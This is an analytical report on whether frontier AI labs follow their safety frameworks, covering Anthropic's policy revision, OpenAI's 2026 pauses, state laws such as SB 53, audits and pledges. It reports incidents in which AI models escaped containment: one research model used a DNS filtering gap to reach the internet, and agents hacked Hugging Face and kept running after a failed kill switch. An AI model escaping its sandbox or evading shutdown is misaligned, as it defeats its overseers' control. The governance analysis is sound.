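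| Nvidia | 16% | 50% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | Not graded |

The percentages in the two middle columns aren't comparable with each other because one benchmark is far more demanding, so the order of the companies is more useful. Anthropic and OpenAI lead in every column, which fits the idea that labs with more detailed frameworks also do more safety work. Google, the main exception, promises little in its framework but has published a good deal of evidence of safety work.

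The agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks. All three sets of scores depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes a lot about safety has an advantage in each. The institute also took its framework indicators and the evidence for them from SaferAI, though its own experts did the grading. One of those experts founded Encode, whose general counsel has publicly criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it.

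### What outsiders can see

Anyone can read a framework, check whether a lab published a system card for a new model, and compare the reported scores with the stated limits. That comparison was enough to judge xAI, because the company had published both the limit and the score. Government testers sometimes get a model before its release and can find out what it can do, as they did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

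Public information wasn't enough to judge the other cases. Outsiders could not see how widely OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex, what the members of its Safety Advisory Group had disagreed about, or when Google had run its extra tests. Outsiders sometimes can't establish even basic facts about staffing, as in the dispute Constantin describes over OpenAI's preparedness team.

This makes open labs look worse than secretive ones. Suppose two labs each break a rule in four of their 20 releases. One publishes its test results for every release, and the other for only five chosen at random. Outsiders will discover all four breaches at the first lab and, on average, one at the second. If the second lab instead withholds its bad results, they will discover none. Precise rules also make a lab look worse, because breaches of them are easier to identify. xAI might have avoided criticism over Grok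 Code Fast 1 if it had promised only to "consider" a model's honesty.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about it and whether they would have done it anyway. A lab with a safety framework could publish a short record with each release, listing the rules that applied, the date of each test, the exact model version tested, and the name of anyone who approved an exception. This record would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. If Google had published one with Deep Think, readers could have seen which model it tested and whether it did so before 12 February.

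## What happens when following a framework becomes costly?

So far, labs have accepted delays of a few weeks but have abandoned a rule that could have stopped them for years. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, before the promise had required it to. OpenAI halted parts of its training in August and September of the same year, though more because of accidents than because of its framework.

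### Why competition might defeat voluntary rules

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher reports. They argue that frontier training runs cost billions of dollars, so a lab depends on investors and on the companies that supply its computing power. Those backers want a return and won't tolerate safety commitments that get in the way of one. In their view, even a lab whose founders care about safety must act much like one that only wants profit, or lose the resources it needs to stay at the frontier. Gallagher adds that any lab that pauses falls behind rivals that don't, and that labs write their own rules and judge their own compliance.

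The premise about investors is the weakest. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) relays a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI. But another investor told Axios the warnings were credible. Investors can also lose a great deal if a lab causes a disaster.

The argument also depends on the length of the delay. If a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a two-week pause uses up about 15 per cent of that lead, while a one-year pause leaves the lab nine months behind. Backers might accept the short pause but refuse to fund the long one. A good test of the prediction would therefore be a written rule that imposes a long delay on one lab while its rivals continue.

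### What Anthropic promised and what it withdrew

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause could have become very expensive. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) would have required a six-month pause if a model had been about to reach a threshold in March and the required security would not be ready until September.

The promise to pause always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, provided Anthropic also pressed the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

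Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to its existing ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

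Anthropic also dropped its lower threshold for automated AI research, which a model would have reached once it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. At that point Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold, a doubling in the speed of AI progress, is much higher.

In return, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports and a Roadmap of dated goals. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. GovAI stresses that Anthropic removed none of its existing safeguards, so the weakening affects only what it will do about more capable models.

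### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped alone, it argued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, telling *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

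Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that the old policy worked well when it set a hard but reachable target. In his view, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on weapons questions without something very like the policy. The work needed help from busy people all over the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partners that sell access to Claude had to run the same classifiers. A public goal that leaders supported made it harder for any one team to delay its part.

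This is direct testimony from a participant, and it strengthens the case that the framework caused the work on misuse. Karnofsky is less sure that the work deserved so much effort. He worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from many small security improvements that would have guarded against a wider range of attacks.

Staff generally understood the levels above ASL-3 to require protection against hackers working for governments, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Teams could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or they could improve security gradually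 and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to a race, where aiming for a personal best produces a faster time than aiming for a world record.

Hermle and Leicht correctly predicted the outcome, but not how hard it would be to reach. Karnofsky began pressing for the change in February 2025 and describes a long and laborious process, so Anthropic did not discard its rule "easily". Both he and Kaplan cite competition from rivals rather than pressure from investors, and Karnofsky also thinks a pause by one company alone would do little good. Company staff would have reasons not to mention investor pressure, though, and a lab that fell behind would probably struggle to raise money.

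### How a strict threshold can distort a test

Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or stop. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

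This kind of pressure can bias a result without anyone lying. Suppose a lab must pause if a model scores 60 or more on a hazard test. The model's true level is 62, but individual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 points, so a single test would come out below 60 about 34 per cent of the time. Now suppose managers accept any score below 60 but otherwise ask for another test, because a pause is so expensive that they want to rule out a mistake. Each request sounds prudent, but because the lab retests only the bad results, the model has about a 72 per cent chance of passing if managers allow up to three tests.

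Many of the choices behind a test are similarly open to bias. Staff decide which tasks to include, how hard to push the model and how to interpret an ambiguous result. If the result could lead to a pause, they have a reason to question every choice that makes the model look dangerous and accept the others unexamined.

Yet in May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. That rule was strict too, but the company could comply without serious harm to itself. A threshold seems most likely to distort a test when crossing it would be ruinous, which is also when accurate results matter most.

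Anthropic responded by removing the automatic penalty. Staff can now write in a Risk Report that a model is dangerous without triggering a shutdown, so they have less reason to play the danger down. But an honest finding may also have no effect. Anthropic could instead keep the penalty and let outsiders judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. It requires outside review of its Risk Reports only for extremely capable models, though Karnofsky says it aims to start regular reviews much sooner. He says suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends at the non-profits that might do the work, and these employees could become major donors to them.

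### A broken promise, or a lesson learned?

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Critics also argued that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. One commenter pointed out that Karnofsky and Amodei both stand to gain financially from Anthropic's success. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which centers on trust, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made the commitments.

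Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for people thinking it had bound itself. But he always regarded the policy as a first attempt, and he would have argued for a much less ambitious one if he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. He was also surprised by how few critics could say exactly who had promised what. METR's original proposal had included an escape clause for labs whose rivals rushed ahead.

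METR's condition for using that clause was that the lab say openly that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this was unrealistic because of what he calls the "grey zone", a long period in which a lab can't show that a model is safe but can't convince anyone that it is dangerous either. By February 2026 Anthropic had spent nine months in that position over biological and chemical weapons, and even a well-funded randomised trial had not settled the question. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone at such a time would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

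The grey zone, where the evidence is ambiguous, is a good argument against pausing as a way to raise the alarm, but a weaker one against having made a promise in advance. A company with a launch at stake is likely to read ambiguous evidence favourably, and a prior promise is meant to guard against that.

If the changes came mainly from learning, we would expect some of them to make the policy harder to follow, but Version 3.0 mostly made it easier. Anthropic withdrew the requirements that could have stopped its work and added reports and goals that take up staff time but don't delay a launch. By this measure, the revision looks more like a retreat than the result of learning. In Anthropic's favour, it made the change before a particular model forced it to, and it openly explained what it was giving up.

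The two GovAI researchers who studied the change disliked it at first but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise and then invoke the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option as the most honest, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Their main worry about other companies is that those companies will loosen their own commitments too, without publishing anything like the Risk Reports.

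### OpenAI's exception for less careful rivals

OpenAI may adjust the requirements in its Preparedness Framework if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. The company said it would make any such change cautiously.

Such a clause has a sensible rationale, because OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding its own model if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's. But it also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose two of three labs have this exception, and the third releases a model with weak safeguards. If one of the two relaxes its rules in response, the other can then point to two competitors instead of one. Anthropic's promise to match stronger safeguards could raise standards instead, though it applies only when the cost is similar.

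A rival's restraint can also weaken without anyone invoking a clause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing down, that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI held back some of its training anyway.

### What set off OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times in 2026, and its framework played a clear part in only some of those decisions.

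| When | What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Role of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models on research systems where they could run code or use tools to reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach | None cited |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | A finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Its threshold set off the pause |
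| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The breach and the Astra finding | One of two reasons given |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | A research model's escape to the internet | None cited |

Press accounts of the events in August emphasize different causes, and each correctly explains part of what happened. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the slowdown to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) attributed the first restrictions on Astra to the possible Critical rating.

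The framework is the best explanation for the restrictions on Astra, because OpenAI's leaders were applying a definition they had written before the model existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also cited an earlier promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if a model's abilities outpaced safety work.

The wider slowdown was due more to the breach. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. The breach had exposed weaknesses in both areas. OpenAI then kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It said this required an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, so the written rules can't have been the only reason for the delay.

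In September, an incident clearly caused OpenAI to pause training. An internal research model was trying to answer a question in an environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the pause lasted until OpenAI had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing. OpenAI also abandoned that model's training and planned to start a new run. Work resumed after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

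OpenAI was still writing the rules during the pause. On 28 September it said it was working on a framework to set down its new training practices, and it published its review procedures in November, after the engineering had changed.

The procedures OpenAI had introduced in August had mixed results. Its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August procedures, staff were supposed to pause the activity for the most serious alerts if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that category, the run went on for about two hours too long. Stopping it on time would have cost far less than an 11-day pause, so the lapse probably had more to do with faulty equipment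 and slow reactions than with commercial pressure.

In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's pauses are the strongest recorded evidence against this. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" while a major rival was saying that it didn't need to stop. But the two pauses with known lengths total only 25 days, and they covered different work. Anthropic's old policy could have required a pause of years. OpenAI had also just suffered a humiliating breach, which led to a Senate investigation, so its framework did not cause the pauses "on its own" in the sense that Hermle and Leicht meant.

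The labs now say they can't manage the pace of development separately. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by frontier labs and government measures that change their incentives. Altman has backed Amodei's call to slow development so that safeguards can catch up. TechSpot reports that this has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, so slowing down together carries a legal risk that a lab would not face by pausing alone.

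## Does a legal duty make labs use their frameworks?

Legal duties have led labs to write more documents, but it is too early to tell whether the duties have changed what engineers build, test or release. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large labs that break their own frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate framework for regulators and kept their existing policy.

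### What the laws require

California's SB 53 applies most fully to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model escapes its developer's control.

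The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the lab's own use of its models. But the lab only has to describe its approach to each topic, and the law sets no minimum standard for that approach. A lab could arguably meet the outside testing requirement by promising to use outside testers when it considers them useful.

With each new model, the lab must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The lab may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation.

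SB 53 as enacted does not require audits, although LegiPlex, a service that tracks bills, lists annual independent audits in its summary of the bill. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's similar law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

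The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories with the most capable models agree to write a safety framework, follow it and report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. GovAI notes that they also agree to describe how they intend a model to behave. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

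### More use, or thinner documents?

One of two plausible predictions is that these laws will make labs use their frameworks more. A company lawyer now has a reason to ask before each launch whether staff ran the promised tests. Safety staff gain an ally with the standing to delay a release, which responsible AI staff at other companies have often lacked. There is some precedent in European privacy law, which practitioners often credit for their awareness of responsible AI.

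The other prediction is that labs will promise less. Suppose a safety team drafts a rule that two outside groups will test every model for three weeks before release. A lawyer points out that one late tester would put the company in breach, and suggests "we involve outside testers where appropriate" instead. The company may keep running the same tests, but nobody can hold it to them. SB 53 encourages this edit because the state can fine a lab for breaking its own rule but not for writing a weak one.

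Both predictions could come true at once. If a lab makes 40 specific promises and keeps 30, its conformance is 75 per cent. If its lawyers then cut the list to the 12 promises it is sure to keep, conformance rises to 100 per cent, but the lab now keeps only 12 enforceable promises instead of 30.

California's fine is probably too small to change a launch decision by itself. By Gallagher's figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $20 billion in spring 2026, so a $1 million fine equaled about 26 minutes of revenue. A lawsuit is likely to cost more than the fine, because it can expose internal records and worry investors. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

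### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and at the time had the most detailed safety policy of any lab, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, although it could have used the existing policy to comply.

Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner. On this reading, it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed promises therefore have no direct legal force, and the new document, which does, contains little to enforce. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the framework to be easy to follow.

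According to Anthropic, the compliance framework explains how it meets SB 53 and other regulation, while the voluntary policy describes what it thinks good practice should be, including where that goes beyond the law. There is a reasonable case for keeping the two separate, since a lab that could be fined for every missed detail would be reluctant to try out an ambitious rule, and Anthropic revised its voluntary policy several times in 2026.

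But companies can still revise their frameworks easily under SB 53. A company that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic publishes its reasons anyway. The ease of revision also weakens part of the critics' case. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company could still have dropped its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026, provided it explained why.

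The separate document matters more for day-to-day breaches. If Anthropic skipped a test that only its voluntary policy required, the state could not fine it for breaking its legal framework. The state could still act if Anthropic falsely claimed to have run the test, because SB 53 bans false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk in general. The law therefore gives the voluntary policy some force, mainly over what the company says about following it.

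Anthropic's case fits the prediction of thinner documents, although Anthropic kept its fuller policy alongside the new one. It doesn't support the other prediction, because Anthropic's best-documented safeguards, the ASL-3 protections, predate the law.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI may not have used its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits the company to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, OpenAI is supposed to assign the model a tier from one to three, and each tier calls for particular safeguards.

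The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the next three major releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how existing practices line up with legal requirements.

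That defence works better for cyberattacks and weapons, since tests for them under the old framework could reasonably count as assessments under the new one. But the Midas Project points out that the old framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger OpenAI's escaped models had just illustrated. Either OpenAI assessed that danger privately, in which case SB 53 appears to require it to publish a summary with each model, or it failed to do what it had promised in its legal framework.

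The state has not announced a ruling on this complaint. If the Midas Project is right, the law led OpenAI to write a document that its evaluators could ignore because they already had another to work from. Three breaches would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, or $12 million if each of the four missing tiers counted separately for each release. The law does not specify how to count breaches.

### Enforcement in the first year

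SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face hack because the state judged it to fall below the threshold for a critical safety incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other incidents count if a catastrophic risk causes harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law after the governor vetoed an earlier bill.

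California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation anyway in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53.

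The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims. But if the number is right, the investigation uncovered far more incidents than SB 53's reporting rules would have, since most of them presumably hurt nobody and so wouldn't have to be reported.

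Even a subpoena may not give the state the records it needs. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The suit could also encourage labs to say less, because the state is treating public assurances about safety as grounds for punishment. A cautious lawyer might tone down the next system card, though it would be better to make sure its claims are true.

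Nobody outside the government can yet count the incidents that labs have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until January 2027.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Evidence from the first year mostly supports this. A campaign group noticed the missing tiers, and Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack.

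Whistleblowers may be harder to rely on. SB 53's new protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A product engineer who noticed a skipped test might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead.

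### How much detail should the state demand?

Thin documents raise the question of whether governments should specify what a framework contains. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published in November, treats this as a choice California still has to make in carrying out SB 53. It warns that early choices like this will shape for years how the state manages AI risk.

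The report defends the law's basic approach. AI changes so fast that regulating early may entrench bad practices, but waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose evidence about them. Government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the evidence to write better rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology.

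This argument is strongest for technical methods, because a law that had named the best jailbreak test of 2025 would already be out of date. But a state could leave the methods to the labs and still require each framework to name its tests, the results that trigger action and the person who must approve an exception. The Carnegie report calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI, but without those details, even better evaluators would have little to verify.

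Gallagher would take standard-writing away from the labs. In the United States, an expert non-profit board overseen by a federal regulator writes the rules for company accounts, so companies don't choose the standards that auditors apply to them. An AI equivalent would directly address the problem of frameworks with little in them, but researchers still disagree about how to measure loss of control, whereas accountants had generations to agree on how to measure profit. It would also be hard to enact. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most burdensome state bills on frontier models failed while more moderate ones became law.

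### What an audit would need to see

Illinois's law will be the first of these state laws to have auditors check labs routinely, not only after a scandal. How much the auditors learn will depend on what they can see.

An auditor needs the original logs as well as the paperwork to confirm that staff ran the promised tests, and a way to check that the logs are for the same version of the model that staff later used. Records of how the lab allocated its computing power also matter, because they can reveal models missing from the official list. The models that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased one, which an audit limited to public products would have missed.

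The auditor should also repeat some of the tests with new questions, in case the lab chose easy ones. It should test the lab's monitoring too. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many labs rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them.

An auditor needs the most sensitive material, such as internal messages and minutes, to find out whether the results affected decisions. According to Duball, *The New York Times* saw emails showing that OpenAI executives pushed for faster testing, and reported that staff had raised security concerns months before the hack. A system card would probably not reveal such a disagreement, but an auditor with access to the emails could find it before an accident.

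Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how far readers can trust an audit. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. They recommend the next level, which gives auditors more access and a broader view of the company, as a near-term goal for the leading labs. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level, and neither of the two highest levels was feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Unless methods improve quickly, the Illinois audits will be better at finding careless mistakes than things a company deliberately hides.

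Timing is another weakness, since a lab that releases a major model every two months will release six between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry, and would create a body to supervise them.

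Independence will be hard to achieve in such a small field. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives incident reports. These moves show how few people have the necessary expertise, though they don't discredit the report. According to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (Johnson, 2026), demand for auditors is likely to grow because California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. If auditors are too few or too rushed, they may approve labs on little evidence, as officials at the US Defense Department did with business systems.

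### The pledges of late 2026

In September 2026, while states were passing laws, the White House obtained another set of promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power, accept independent evaluation, and have an independent board-level committee review reports on their internal controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it.

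On paper, this pledge goes further than California's law, SB 53, because it includes independent evaluation. But a company that breaks SB 53 can be sued, while one that breaks the pledge mainly risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure. Companies have a patchy record of keeping their earlier White House promises, so they may not keep this pledge.

The Dumfries House Principles, which followed in December, are closer to the AI ethics principles of the previous decade. After a meeting hosted by King Charles, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit. One is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", but an engineer could not tell from that phrase which test to run. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*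 that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

The White House pledge has since become more specific. LaCasse reports that companies are due to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The penalty for missing a deadline, if there is one, is unknown. Outsiders should at least be able to check whether the committees exist, though a company can appoint a committee without giving it the power to stop a release.

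## Which features predict that a framework will be used?

Regular checks on whether projects comply have the strongest statistical link with framework use of all the recommended features. This finding comes from a Dutch survey, which can't show that the checks caused the compliance. Hospitals provide a rare causal test, because researchers have introduced the same safety checklist in many of them and recorded what happened to patients. Case histories are the only evidence for several other features, including a named person with the power to stop a release.

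### Ten techniques in 116 organisations

Foorthuis, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2011), in *On course, but not there yet*, surveyed 293 people at 116 organisations in the Netherlands who drew up an enterprise architecture, had to apply one, or both. They asked how often projects followed the architecture, and about ten techniques for getting them to follow it, such as document templates and meetings between architects and project staff. As far as they knew, nobody had modelled conformance statistically before.

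Considered individually, eight of the ten techniques were associated with higher conformance. The exceptions were financial incentives and managers' formal approval of the architecture. Such approval is common, reported by about 80 per cent of respondents, but it is a poor predictor of whether projects comply.

These simple comparisons can mislead because techniques tend to occur together. An organisation that checks its projects probably also helps them, so an effect attributed to one technique may partly come from the other. Foorthuis and colleagues separated the techniques with ordinal regression, a method for answers that have an order but no exact distances between them, such as "seldom", "sometimes" and "frequently". It estimates how the chance of reporting higher conformance changes with one technique while the others stay the same.

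Three techniques stood out: assessing projects for compliance, having managers promote the architecture, and giving projects practical help. Each coefficient in the table below compares other respondents with those whose organisations *always* used the technique. A more negative number means lower conformance.

| Technique | Never or seldom | Sometimes | Frequently | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
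| Assessing projects for compliance | −2.34 | −2.51 | −1.05 | 0 |
| Managers promoting the architecture | −1.52 | −0.91 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Helping projects to apply it | −0.95 | −0.98 | −0.90 | 0 |

The coefficients are easier to understand as probabilities. If *s* is the sum of an organisation's three coefficients, the model gives the probability that a respondent reports conformance "sometimes" or less often as 1 − exp(−exp(−4.51 − *s*)). If managers frequently promote the architecture and architects frequently help, but the organisation seldom or never assesses projects, *s* is −4.46 and the probability is 61 per cent. That leaves a 39 per cent chance that the respondent says projects conform frequently or always. This chance rises to 77 per cent if the organisation frequently assesses projects, and to 91 per cent if it always does.

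The other two techniques, promotion by managers and help, matter less. With everything else at "frequently", moving promotion from seldom or never to always raises the chance of use from 70 to 93 per cent. The same change in help raises it from 76 to 90 per cent.

These smaller effects depend on very few respondents. Only about 12 said that managers always promoted the architecture, and about 15 said that projects always got help. The coefficients for help are almost identical at the three lower levels, so the whole estimated benefit comes from those 15 or so, and a few people who answered "always" to every question could have produced it. The result for assessments is more reliable, because about 47 people answered "always" and those who answered "frequently" also reported much higher conformance than those who answered "seldom".

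A model using all three techniques had a fit of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that knowing about the techniques doesn't improve the prediction. A more common version of the same model had a fit of 0.43, so the high figure depends a good deal on which version is used.

Foorthuis and colleagues suggest that assessments may have an effect because they signal that managers care about the architecture, or because project teams want to avoid a confrontation. Among the 275 people whose organisations assessed at least some projects, half said that projects needed the assessment to get permission to build. But the published results don't compare those assessments with ones that had no such consequence. The survey therefore supports assessing projects, but doesn't show whether making the assessment a condition of permission to build adds anything.

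The survey also can't show whether financial rewards or penalties work. Of the respondents, 83.5 per cent said their organisations seldom or never used them, which left too few users for a useful comparison. Foorthuis and colleagues suspect that organisations are missing an opportunity by not using them more.

### Conformance and benefits

Many respondents thought the architecture helped people understand a problem but not solve it. While 74.1 per cent rated it good or very good for giving insight into the organisation's complexity, only 29.4 per cent did so for controlling that complexity, and 13.4 per cent for controlling costs. Since 65 per cent said that projects frequently or always conformed to the architecture, this looks like a means–ends gap, in which people follow a framework but it doesn't achieve its aims.

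Conformance was associated with higher ratings of the benefits, though. In a follow-up, *A Theory Building Study of Enterprise Architecture Practices and Benefits*, Foorthuis, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2020) proposed that techniques work indirectly, by improving conformance and people's understanding of the organisation. They added organised exchanges of knowledge to the list of important techniques. They also point out that the effect of conformance depends on the quality of the architecture. The follow-up reuses the original data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

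All these figures are the impressions of people who had a stake in the answer. Nearly 60 per cent of respondents had helped to create their organisation's architecture. Of those who only created one, 71 per cent thought it a good instrument overall, compared with 53 per cent of those who only had to apply one. Similarly, 75 per cent of the first group thought that conforming projects delivered the desired quality more often, compared with 42 per cent of the second. Only eight of the 293 respondents worked as programmers, so the survey provides little evidence of how engineers see it.

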